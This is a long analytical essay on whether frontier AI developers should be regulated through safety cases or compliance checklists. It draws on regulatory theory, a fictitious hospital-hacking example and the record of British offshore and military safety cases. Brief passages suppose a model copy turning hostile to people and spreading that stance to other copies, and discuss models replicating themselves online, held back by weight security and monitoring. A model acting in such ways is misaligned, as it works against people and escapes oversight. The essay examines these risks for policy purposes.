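# Safety cases or compliance checklists: how to regulate frontier AI developers

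## What a safety case is and how it differs from a checklist

A safety case is an organised argument in which a company uses evidence to show that its system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways write safety cases for their regulators, who read them before deciding whether to grant a licence. With a compliance checklist, the regulator instead lists steps to take or features to install, and an inspector marks each one as done or not done. Researchers, governments and some AI companies have proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models too, which raises the question of whether a regulator could require a safety case in place of a checklist.

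### Claims, arguments and evidence

Most writers borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056. The standard, as reproduced in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines it as a structured argument that rests on a body of evidence. The argument must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the system's safety in one particular use and environment. (ASEMS is the ministry's online safety manual for people who buy and manage military equipment.) A safety case therefore applies only to a specific use and setting, so one for flying a drone over an empty firing range does not cover flying the same drone over a town.

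The claim is what the company asserts, the evidence is what it has learned from testing, analysis or experience, and the argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that the top claim must be about an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough", rather than a process, such as "we tested it with the best techniques". The reader should presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. "Safe enough" must also be defined. The paper offers, only as an illustration, a definition in which a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million per year.

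The ministry ranks safety arguments by strength. Deductions rank highest because the evidence already contains the conclusion. Inductions, which extrapolate from the evidence to untested situations, rank second, and appeals to expert judgement or custom rank last. The ministry also gives more weight to evidence about the product than to evidence about how carefully its makers worked. Arguments about an AI model would seldom rank above induction, since most knowledge of a model comes from tests on a small sample of its possible uses.

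A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the reasoning that connects them. ASEMS tells staff to keep challenging the case throughout the system's life "in an attempt to refute" it. If they find counter-evidence, they may have to take the system out of service.

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, in one of two notations. Claims Arguments Evidence has a symbol for each of its three parts, and a reader follows the tree down from the top claim to the test reports. Goal Structuring Notation originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, sets out its rules. In this notation, a claim is a "goal", a step of reasoning is a "strategy" and a reference to evidence is a "solution", with further symbols for context, assumptions and justifications.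 No goal may support itself, even indirectly, and the 2021 version includes a way to draw challenges. The standard also warns that writing an argument in the notation does not make it true.

The full safety case is a collection of documents kept up to date from the system's first concept to its disposal. People sign the safety case report, which summarizes the case at one moment. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) insist on maintaining the case throughout the system's life because the alternative is paper safety, which means documents that assert safety without having changed how anyone designs or runs the system. A company that writes its first argument the week before release can change little about the system by then.

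### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Buhl and colleagues use "frontier developer" to mean an organisation that designs and trains such a model from start to finish, which excludes a firm that builds a legal assistant on top of somebody else's model.

Many of these developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. A framework covers the whole company and every frontier model it makes, whereas a safety case covers one model in one kind of use. Both are relevant to whether a particular release was in order. An adherence audit checks that the company followed its own framework. A safety case must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, for instance why the company set its capability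 threshold where it did. In an external review, people outside the company assess that explanation.

### Rules that fix the means and rules that fix the end

Prescriptive rules, including checklists, require a company to take specific actions, such as fitting a particular guard or running a particular test. A management-based rule requires the company to plan, document and follow its own process for controlling risk. Under such a rule, a food manufacturer must work out where contamination could enter its production line and write its own controls. Coglianese and Lazer (2001), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe this as a shift of discretion from the regulator to the firm. In the later journal version (2003), they see disagreement about what good management is as a difficulty with this approach.

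A goal-based rule sets the outcome a company must achieve and lets the company choose how to achieve it. An official who regulated oil wells explained the reasoning to a Canadian parliamentary committee by saying that a driver who keeps to the speed limit may still be driving dangerously (testimony on openparliament.ca). Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law, calls that law "primarily goal-setting, not prescriptive".

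An inspector can't tick off a goal the way they would a required step, so the company has to show that it has met the goal. A safety case is a way to do that. Hamilton recounts in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* that when the Ministry of Defence revised its standard in January 2005, it stopped requiring specific processes and instead asked suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases.

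In practice, these types of regulation mix. Coglianese and Menzies, who worked on a US National Academies study of safety regulation, complain that labels such as "prescriptive" and "performance-based" are ambiguous and often misleading. A British military safety case must contain evidence that the project has complied with every applicable law and standard, including the absolute ones, so it includes a checklist. The ministry's manual on aircraft safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a worked claim-argument-evidence example in one chapter and a checklist in the next. Management-based rules are also easy to turn into a checklist, because an inspector can mark whether a plan exists and whether the company followed it.

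### As low as reasonably practicable

Much of British safety law requires companies to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Risk here means the likelihood that a hazard will do harm, together with the size of the harm. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, on whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. He could leave the measure out only if he showed that this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

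HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1m to spare five staff bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not. The ALARP test favours safety, so a company may have to pay £2m for a reduction in risk worth £1m, which an ordinary cost-benefit rule would not require. HSE has no formula for how far cost may exceed benefit, except that the margin grows with the risk. A company also cannot refuse a measure on the grounds that it cannot afford it.

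Reducing risk to ALARP still leaves some residual risk after all the safeguards, and someone has to decide to accept it. Feakins and colleagues point out that a model with even a negligible chance of causing extinction would seem to involve an infinite harm, and they look to ALARP to resolve the problem. ALARP seems unlikely to do so by itself, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. The person who accepts the risk must first put a finite size on the harm and be ready to defend that figure.

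Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells its inspectors that most of their judgements probably involve comparing what a company does with recognised good practice, much of it in written codes. A company that departs from good practice has to show that its own measures work at least as well. The company and the inspector go back to first principles only where there is no established good practice to follow, as can happen with a new technology. Goal-based regulation in Britain therefore relies on a large stock of tried measures, many of which could appear on a checklist.

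### One hazard, written up both ways

Suppose a developer wants to release a mid-sized model through paid accounts. The hazard is that the model helps a person with no training in computer security to break into a hospital's network, where an intruder could lock the patient records. The example and its numbers are fictitious. A checklist for this hazard might have five items:

1. The developer ran a standard set of hacking tests on the model before release and filed the scores.
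2. The model refused at least 95% of a fixed set of 500 requests for help with breaking into networks.
3. An outside security firm spent at least ten working days trying to get round the refusals.
4. The developer keeps usage logs for twelve months.
5. A named employee has the duty to report serious misuse to the regulator within 72 hours.

The safety case starts from the outcome. Its top claim is that an unskilled person with this model has no materially better chance of breaking into a hospital network than the same person with a search engine. The claim applies only if nobody can download the model and customers can reach it only through the developer's own service, either in a chat window or by connecting their own software. The case lapses after twelve months or when the developer retrains the model. Three sub-claims support the top claim.

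| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Even with its refusals switched off, the model cannot bring an unskilled person through a whole break-in. | A trial on a replica hospital network: 30 untrained volunteers had the model and 30 had a search engine. Nobody in either group reached the patient records. |
| The refusals withhold most of the partial help the model could give. | The outside security firm's report on its attempts to get round them. |
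| Staff notice an attacker and close the account in time. | A drill with 40 planted accounts, of which staff closed 36 within a day. |

The first sub-claim is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. The safety case relies mainly on this sub-claim, and the other two are there in case it proves wrong. The developer has also recorded a defeater, which is a reason the argument might fail. In the trial the volunteers typed every command themselves, but a customer could connect the model to free software that lets it run commands, read the error messages and try again. A person with no technical knowledge might then get much further, in which case the trial would no longer support the sub-claim.

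The developer can respond by repeating the trial with such software, or by narrowing the context and closing the outside connection. It can also drop the inability argument and rely on refusals and monitoring, but then the four accounts that staff missed in the drill become a serious problem. For a much more capable model, this may be the only option. None of this affects the checklist, whose five items would all stay ticked even if someone published the free software the day after release.

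An inspector using the checklist asks for the test scores, the refusal results, the security firm's report, the logs and the employee's name. This might take a few days, and a second inspector would very probably reach the same result. If the logs are missing, the developer has clearly breached the rules. If all five items are in order, the inspector has no grounds to object, even if the developer trained the model on those same 500 requests. The regulator was responsible for deciding whether the five items were enough when it wrote the checklist.

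With a safety case, the inspector has to look for the weak step in the argument. An easily missed one is the size of a trial. Even if none of 30 volunteers succeeded, the true success rate could be 9.5%, because a trial of that size would then still produce no successes about one time in twenty (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Such a rate would matter because a popular model has a great many users. The inspector may also ask why the developer does not check the identity of every customer who asks about network intrusion, and under ALARP the developer must then show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE can reject a safety case, ask the company to consider another option or stop the work. Two inspectors could well disagree about which response the case deserves.

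Replacing checklists with safety cases makes sense only if three questions have good answers. One is whether anyone can verify the argument a safety case makes. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, who favour safety cases, admit that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that frontier systems are safe. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues conclude in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that full and correct safety cases are still out of reach.

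In the Ministry of Defence, the person who authorises a safety case report accepts responsibility if its argument is wrong, and under ASEMS a regulator's approval does not remove that responsibility. The ministry can rely on a chain of named people with formally delegated duties. A private developer has such a chain only if it sets one up or the law requires it.

A regulator may not be able to judge the argument in a safety case. HSE's inspectors rely on their knowledge of good practice in the industry and of other designs the company might have chosen. But according to HSE's guidance, even industries that work under safety cases may lack good practice covering all the risks, and a regulator of frontier AI would start with far less good practice to draw on.

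## Regulatory theory: the arguments for and against

Scholars of regulation were arguing about how much to leave to companies long before anyone proposed safety cases for AI. Most of their arguments carry over, because they depend only a little on the product and mostly on who has the relevant knowledge and how hard that knowledge is to check. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) describes a spectrum from high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a prescribed protocol for testing a model's dangerous capabilities. A checklist is a set of specific rules, while a safety case is used with principles, because a developer writes it to show that a system meets one.

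### What the developer knows

Coglianese and Lazer argue that if a regulator could research, monitor and enforce for free, every type of regulation would work equally well, because the regulator could write an infinitely detailed rule and revise it whenever the technology changed. In practice, a company can usually find out more cheaply than a government how its own operations cause harm, so the type of rule matters. If the regulator can measure the harm, or something closely related to it, it can set a limit and let companies choose their methods. If companies have similar operations and stable technology, it can prescribe the method. If neither is true, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for making companies plan for themselves.

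Frontier AI seems to belong in that last group. A regulator can't measure how well a developer prevents catastrophes by counting them, because the goal is to have none. The technology also changes quickly, and Buhl and colleagues say the systems lack standard designs. They expect developers to keep some knowledge advantage over regulators even if the law requires disclosure, because part of what developers' staff know is hard to convey.

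But a company that knows how to prevent harm may not want to pay for it. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the company first decides whether to plan, at a cost Cp, and then whether to carry out the plan. It learns the payoff M from carrying out the plan only after planning, so at the start it can only compare Cp with the expected payoff, E(M). The regulator can penalise the company for not planning, or for planning and then not acting.

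| Is planning worth it to the company? | Is acting on the plan worth it? | What the regulator must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes: E(M) > Cp | Yes: M > 0 | Nothing |
| No: E(M) < Cp | Yes: M > 0 | Planning |
| Yes: E(M) > Cp | No: M < 0 | Action |
| No: E(M) < Cp | No: M < 0 | Planning and action |

Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to carry out their plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer think regulators more often need to enforce both planning and implementation.

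Enforcing action alone can backfire. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will save it $1m, so it expects to gain $100,000 and will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will turn up a problem the regulator will force it to fix for $2m, the expected gain becomes an expected loss of $100,000, and the company would rather not plan. An AI developer that must fix whatever its tests uncover has the same reason to test less. A safety case partly removes that reason, because a developer that runs no tests has no test evidence to put in its case. But the developer can still choose tests it expects to pass. Coglianese and Lazer therefore want the regulator to see how the company planned as well as what it concluded, and they mention whistleblower protection and independent measurements as ways to do this.

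### Outdated rules and unforeseen hazards

Schuett and colleagues imagine a specific rule requiring developers to train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they would rate highly. This rule would hold every developer to one method, even if researchers later found flaws in it. Buhl and colleagues add that under such rules, developers have no incentive to invent safety practices beyond those required. With a safety case, a developer can use a new method as soon as it can defend that method.

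This argument is stronger for some rules than for others. In the fictitious hospital checklist, the fixed set of 500 test requests would become less useful as developers learned what was in it, which would happen soon. The duty to report serious misuse within 72 hours would stay useful for longer because it doesn't depend on how the model works. Schuett and colleagues allow for this difference by choosing the level of detail separately for each requirement.

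A checklist also covers only the hazards that its author foresaw. Rules that fix an outcome can have the same defect. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that the reasons for preferring such rules remain largely theoretical. His summary of the article, the Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), describes how US regulators required child-resistant containers for medicines. The companies complied, but adults also found the containers hard to open, and many left their aspirin bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning children. Early air bags passed a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man, but put children and smaller adults at additional risk.

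Both of those goals were too narrow. "The system is safe enough" is much wider, but it leaves the developer to list the hazards, and that list may have gaps too. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, repeat safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that safety arguments often omit important considerations and that reviewers may not notice. They want outside experts to write a "risk case" arguing that each system is dangerous, and the regulator to read it alongside the safety case before deciding. The regulator could pay for this work so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

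Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have considered risk cases and rejected them. They also point out that the original proposal, from the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, was to replace safety cases with risk cases. The rejection of that proposal is weak evidence against using the two together. The ministry already instructs its staff to try to refute their own safety cases, and Clymer and colleagues would give the same job to people who don't work for the developer.

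Even without a risk case, a reviewer has more freedom under a safety case than an inspector has under a checklist. If the reviewer thinks of a new hazard, she can ask the developer about it the same day, while the inspector has to wait until someone changes the rule to add it to the checklist.

### The burden of proof

The best argument for safety cases is probably that they can move the burden of proof to the developer, which matters most where nobody knows which safeguards would be enough. Buhl and colleagues accept that no one yet knows how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. They see this as a reason to hold those systems back, rather than to delay using safety cases. Under a checklist, the developer would benefit from this ignorance, because a regulator cannot require a safeguard that nobody has invented, and a system that passed every existing item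 could go on sale.

Requiring a safety case does not automatically put the burden of proof on the developer, however. Coglianese treats the burden of proof as a separate choice in the design of a rule, alongside how specific the required outcome is and how the regulator determines whether a company has achieved it. A law could require a safety case and still allow the developer to release its model unless the regulator objected within thirty days. Much of the burden would then return to the regulator, which would have to find any flaw before the deadline.

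Another objection is political. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks his field spends far too much effort on scenarios with enough political will for costly and inconvenient safety measures. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubts that companies could make convincing safety cases if powerful systems arrive soon, and he prefers plain risk analysis wherever a company would go ahead regardless. He worries that people are building tests that could support a safety case but wouldn't change anyone's actions if they revealed a danger.

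Joshua Clymer, first author of *Safety Cases*, now partly shares this view. In the near term, he would have companies report the risks they observe instead of trying to convince everyone that their systems are safe. Such reports take less work, and they are politically easier to require because they restrict development less. He advises people in the United States to avoid the term "safety case" because it is associated with slow European regulation. Another expert, who answered the same questions anonymously, disagreed, saying that because developers are eager to release systems that may be unsafe, the law should make them argue that those systems are safe enough.

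These experts seem to disagree mainly about what governments will be willing to do. Developers can't be held to a burden of proof unless someone can stop the release. Where no one can, an honest report of the dangers is more useful than a weak argument that there are none.

### Legal uncertainty, unequal treatment and cost

A developer can tell beforehand whether it will pass a checklist, but may not know whether its safety case is acceptable until the regulator has read it. A rival with much the same system may get a different answer. Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors find it hard to enforce vague criteria without being arbitrary. Some inspectors may also become too close to a company and use the ambiguity in its favour. As Buhl and colleagues note, rules are usually public and fairly short, while safety cases may be long, technical and partly confidential, so outsiders may be unable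 to check whether the regulator treated two developers alike.

A regulator can reduce this uncertainty in several ways. Buhl and colleagues suggest that it publish guidance on how it reviews safety cases, explain individual decisions and submit to audits. Clymer and colleagues cite the assessment principles published by Britain's nuclear regulator as a model for such guidance. Coglianese and Lazer advise regulators to get involved earlier when the criteria are unclear. Canada, for example, approves fish processors' food safety plans in advance, whereas the United States does not. However, guidance that removed the uncertainty entirely would amount to a checklist.

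Checklists also carry the risk that companies win over their regulator. Buhl and colleagues think lobbyists may find it easier to influence the writing of a rule than the review of a safety case. A weak rule would also benefit every developer while it stayed in force, whereas a lenient review would benefit only one.

Cost is a weaker objection for now. Buhl and colleagues separate the cost of managing risk well, which responsible developers should already be paying, from the cost of keeping records and writing the argument. In 2024 only a handful of well-funded companies built frontier models, and they could afford both, but Buhl and colleagues are unsure whether the number will stay so small. Clymer recalls that in industries such as nuclear power, people write hundreds of pages, which officials review very slowly. The anonymous expert adds that a general-purpose model has so many applications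 that it would need many safety cases, each of them a lot of work. If that is right, the cost grows with the number of uses as well as the number of developers.

### Motivated reasoning

Greenblatt also objects to safety cases because he expects writing them to have bad effects on researchers' thinking, since their task is to argue that a model is safe. A researcher with that task may stop looking once she has found enough support for that conclusion.

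Clymer, by contrast, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers, and he says they made him notice a problem he would otherwise have missed. A fault too rare to appear in testing could still appear after release, when the model has far more conversations. If one copy of the model became hostile to people and passed on to other copies the argument that had persuaded it, the fault could spread. He concluded that developers may need several models that do not share the same faults.

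Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt has described a badly made safety case. In their tradition, engineers collect evidence about risks throughout development, so a proper safety case contains the evidence he wants. That is a fair account of good practice, but it does not address the incentives of the people who write safety cases. They still work for a company that wants to release its product, and good practice depends on somebody inside the company being free to say that the argument fails.

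Buhl and colleagues propose that different parts of the company write, review and stress-test the safety case. They admit that an independent ethics board may have little time and little practical experience of the models, while the internal safety team has the time and experience but is less independent.

Developers can cheat or cut corners under other kinds of rules as well. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years, according to The Regulatory Review, although the limits were numerical and officials could test for them. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that safety cases are harder to game than rules. Which is easier to game depends on how often rules have loopholes and how often reviewers accept poor arguments.

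### An illustration with invented numbers

Every number in this illustration is invented. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which one in five is unsafe. That makes 200 unsafe systems and 800 safe ones. Under a safety-case regime, the developers of unsafe systems manage to produce a persuasive case 80% of the time, which gives 160 persuasive cases for unsafe systems. Reviewers catch a share d of these and accept the rest. They also accept 95% of the safe systems, or 760. The chance that an accepted system is unsafe is then

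160 × (1 − d) / [160 × (1 − d) + 760]

Under the checklist regime, every safe system passes, and so do half of the unsafe ones.

| Regime | Unsafe systems accepted | Safe systems accepted | Chance that an accepted system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case, d = 25% | 120 | 760 | 120/880 ≈ 13.6% |
| Safety case, d = 90% | 16 | 760 | 16/776 ≈ 2.1% |
| Checklist | 100 | 800 | 100/900 ≈ 11.1% |

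The safety case does worse than the checklist when reviewers are poor and about five times better when they are excellent. The two do equally well when reviewers catch about 41% of the persuasive but wrong cases. This break-even point depends on the quality of the checklist. If the list goes out of date and three-quarters of the unsafe systems pass it, the chance that an accepted system is unsafe rises to 15.8% (150/950), and reviewers need to catch only about 11% of the persuasive but wrong cases for the safety case to do as well as the checklist. The share of systems that are unsafe to begin with does not change the break-even point, because it affects both regimes in the same proportion.

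The calculation treats all unsafe systems as equally dangerous, although a reviewer who catches many minor faults but misses a catastrophic one has done badly. It does not count the harm from delay or from wrongly rejecting 40 safe systems. It also holds d constant, even though developers would learn over time which arguments persuade reviewers.

Perhaps the most important omission is that either regime could change how many systems are unsafe before review. If writing safety cases led developers to find and fix faults, so that only one system in ten was unsafe, the figure would fall to about 6.6% (60/915) even with the poor reviewers. A good checklist could have a similar effect by requiring safeguards that developers would otherwise skip.

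Schuett and colleagues' recommendation depends on much the same comparison. They favour starting with principles under close oversight. They list seven assumptions behind this, including that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty and that regulators, despite their limited expertise, are better able to assess what companies do than to write detailed rules. They add that anyone who rejects the assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

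The assumption about regulators matters most here, and it could be wrong. In its favor, judging a finished argument is often easier than thinking of one. But a regulator can spend a year writing a checklist with help from outside experts, while a reviewer has to judge each safety case against the developer's own specialists, probably with a release date approaching. Coglianese and Lazer mention that American meat inspectors, though present in every plant, typically lacked the technical expertise to evaluate the companies' safety plans. Schuett and colleagues themselves call for regulators to build up their capacity urgently.

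### Minimum rules plus a safety case

A regulator can also require both. In the illustration, suppose that a system must pass the checklist before reviewers read its safety case, and that they catch only 25% of the persuasive cases for unsafe systems. Of the 200 unsafe systems, 100 pass the checklist, 80 of those come with a persuasive case, and reviewers accept 60. The chance that an accepted system is unsafe is then 7.3% (60/820), lower than with either method alone.

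This assumes that passing the checklist is unrelated to writing a persuasive case, but a developer that is good at one may well be good at the other. If all 100 unsafe systems that passed the checklist came with a persuasive case, the figure would be 9.0% (75/835), which is a smaller improvement.

American food regulation has worked this way. The Department of Agriculture requires meat processors to write and follow their own plans for controlling contamination, and it has also set limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Coglianese and Lazer explain that the limits would not be enough alone, because inspectors can test only a few samples and the meat sometimes ships before the results arrive. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the department had exceeded its authority with the *Salmonella* standard, which partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. A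 minimum rule needs a basis in the statute, and it should measure something the company controls.

For frontier AI, Buhl and colleagues suggest specific rules for the risks that experts understand better and for particular safeguards that every developer should have. The safety case would cover the rest. However, more detailed rules leave developers less freedom to find better methods.

One compromise is to keep the binding rule general and put the detail into guidance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for food processors. A company that follows the guidance will probably have an acceptable plan, while one that departs from it must show scientifically that its own measures are adequate. British inspectors treat established good practice in a similar way. Coglianese and Lazer see a risk that companies will come to treat the guidance as binding and so lose the flexibility in practice.

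A regulator with little experience could begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases, even if it had no power to block a release. Buhl and colleagues suggest this as an interim step that would let officials practise and learn what the best developers do. During this period, developers would not have to prove to the regulator that a system is safe before releasing it. After an accident, a court could still use the safety case to judge whether the developer had been negligent.

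### Turning accepted arguments into hard standards

Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that regulators turn the guidelines for safety cases into hard standards, meaning requirements that a system either meets or does not. In their aviation example, a navigation system must locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles with a stated reliability. They argue that hard standards are more objective and improve accountability. They are inconsistent about how far to go, proposing this "where appropriate" in their list of recommendations but "to the greatest extent possible" in their explanation.

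Their AI example is Anthropic's 2023 commitment to take specific measures to protect a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, if the model became able to survive and replicate on the internet. Clymer and colleagues supply an argument for this standard, which is that a model is likely safe if it cannot replicate by itself, or if its weights are secure *and* the developer monitors closely enough what it does on the company's servers.

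The standard, as they describe it, covers the weights, but the argument also requires monitoring. A developer could therefore meet the standard with no monitoring, and the argument would fail. This supports their advice to state explicitly which argument each standard is based on, because a reader who saw only the standard could not tell that monitoring was missing.

Feakins and colleagues reject the whole proposal. They write that hard standards are rigid, whereas a safety case changes with the system and its setting. People adopted safety cases as part of goal-based regulation because they wanted arguments that fit the context. In their view, turning those arguments into fixed rules would remove the reason for having safety cases.

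Their objection is convincing for the newest systems, because a standard that officials derived from last year's argument could give false comfort about a model with new abilities. It is less convincing for systems behind the frontier. Buhl and colleagues propose that regulators learn from safety cases which practices work best, and then write these into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. Developers of those systems would not have to prepare a full case, and reviewers could spend their time on harder ones. Britain's goal-based regulators, who have a large body of written good practice, have long done something similar.

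Similar capability is not a sufficient test, however, because a safety case also depends on the setting. In the hospital example, the volunteers in the trial typed every command themselves. Suppose the regulator had made that trial a standard for all models of the same size. Once free software let a model run its own commands, any later model could pass the trial and still help an unskilled person break in. The regulator would have to record the known defeaters next to the standard, have somebody keep watching for them, and withdraw the standard when one came true.

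## The record of safety cases in other industries

Britain has the longest record of regulating by safety case. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Several other industries followed, often after a disaster. Most of the evidence on how well safety cases have worked comes from accident inquiries and comparisons of accident figures before and after the rules changed.

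### Piper Alpha and the offshore regulations

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform about 120 miles off the Scottish coast, and killed 167 people. The government asked a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry, and he reported in 1990. *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014), a report by staff of the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, summarizes his findings at length.

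Cullen found that the platform's operator, Occidental Petroleum, had no system for examining unlikely but potentially disastrous events. He thought the detailed, prescriptive offshore rules of the time gave operators too little flexibility and stifled innovation. He also argued that equipment failures and human errors can combine in so many ways that the same major accident hardly ever happens twice. If he was right, a rule that a regulator adds after one major accident will usually not cover the next one.

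He recommended that operators write a safety case for every installation, as owners of hazardous plants on land already had to under 1984 regulations. He saw the safety case first as a way for an operator to demonstrate "to itself" that its activities were safe, and also as the basis for regulation. He wanted other regulations on specific features of the installations to complement it, because he did not expect it to be enough alone.

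The government accepted all of this. According to Hansard (1990), the British parliamentary record, operators would keep the primary responsibility for safety and the regulator would continuously review their cases. The regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, and companies had until 30 November 1995 to get their cases accepted. After that, it was illegal to operate an installation without an accepted case (HSE, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995).

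By the end of March 1995, HSE's reviewers had sent companies 13 notes about problems that had to be solved before HSE would accept a safety case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. In a limited sample, almost 45% of the notes concerned engineering, and another 40% concerned the analysis of hazards and risks. Some companies installed new equipment or better fire protection for escape routes as a result. Companies had resolved most of the problems by the end of March, which suggests that HSE got much of what it wanted by negotiating. *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) reports that operators finished putting the new regime into effect in November 1995.

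### Accident figures before and after

The number of deaths and major injuries offshore fell steeply in these years. The figures below come from a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1999).

| Year | Total | Deaths | Major injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 | 107 | 12 | 95 |
| 1991–92 | 101 | 13 | 88 |
| 1992–93 | 87 | 5 | 82 |
| 1993–94 | 59 | 1 | 58 |
| 1994–95 | 43 | 1 | 42 |
| 1995–96 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
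| 1996–97 | 31 | 2 | 29 |
| 1997–98 | 44 | 3 | 41 |

The deaths in 1991–92 include those in a helicopter accident at the Cormorant Alpha platform. The rules on reporting injuries changed in 1996, so the last two rows are not comparable with the others.

The total fell by about a fifth before the regulations took effect, then halved in the next two years, while companies were writing their safety cases and HSE was reviewing them. This is what one would expect if writing the cases produced most of the safety benefit. HSE also suggested that companies' knowing a regulator would probe their cases may have improved safety at least as much as the review itself. Safety cases may also explain some of the earlier fall, because companies knew from Cullen's report that the requirement was coming.

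But much else changed at the same time. Operators expected to have spent £750 million on safety measures between the disaster and the end of 1990, before the regulations existed, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*. A separate 1989 law dealt with emergency valves on pipelines. Responsibility for offshore safety moved to HSE from the energy department, which had also overseen production, and some people considered that a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. By March 1996 the government had made four sets of new offshore safety regulations, according to Hansard (1996).

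The companies disagreed about what had changed their safety management. Researchers at Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 of them for HSE. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. One manager called the regulations a "happy coincidence" because his company had been changing its management anyway. The researchers estimated that the industry spent £2.3–2.6 billion in response to Piper Alpha and the Cullen report from 1988 to the end of 1995, and attributed about half of it to the safety-case regulations.

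HSE's evaluation also contains the most impressive figure in favour of safety cases, a reduction of about 70% in the risk of death. It came from 13 installations whose safety cases gave the risk both before and after planned improvements. In total, the companies expected 4 deaths a year before the work and 1.19 after it. The companies and their contractors calculated these figures, and HSE had not yet observed any such fall in deaths. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and their owners were rebuilding them partly for commercial reasons. HSE warned that the regulations were probably only one of several causes.

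The newest platform in the sample started production in 1993 and was probably designed after Piper Alpha, yet its safety case still identified changes that would cut the risk to a worker from 1.1 in 1,000 per year to 0.44 in 1,000. Old equipment can't explain why that reduction was still possible. But this is only one platform, and the company again estimated the risk itself.

Norway offers a rough comparison. It took a similar goal-based approach after 123 people died on a floating hostel for oil workers in 1980. It expects operators to write documents like safety cases and show them to the regulator on request, but does not make operators submit them for acceptance. According to CSB staff, a 1999 Aberdeen study for HSE found that reported accident rates fell in both countries until 1994 and then rose slightly up to 1997. The two countries' rates would probably have diverged if Britain's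 acceptance procedure had been the main cause of its improvement. The comparison is less informative about goal-based regulation as a whole, since both countries had it.

Later figures are also encouraging but hard to interpret. Leaks of oil and gas, which can cause explosions, declined in the British North Sea between 2000 and 2013. From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies worked in both. A US presidential commission attributed the difference to culture and regulation. That may well be true, but safety case requirements were only one of many differences between Europe and America.

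But HSE found serious problems on North Sea installations between 2004 and 2007, more than ten years after the regulations took effect. Companies had put off maintenance and not tested safety-critical equipment enough, and pipes and valves had deteriorated. CSB staff answer that the regime could adapt, because HSE then made ageing equipment a priority for its inspectors. However, the accepted safety cases had not prevented the neglect, and HSE learned of it by inspecting the equipment.

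Acheampong's study of the British regime, from Aberdeen, reports some reduction in injuries, deaths and leaks, but also that very little analytical work has examined the link between these outcomes and the safety-case regulations. It seems fair to credit the reforms after Piper Alpha as a whole with making the North Sea safer, but nobody has shown how much safety cases contributed.

### The Nimrod safety case

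On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the government's inquiry into the loss and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a 2017 talk to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he said that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

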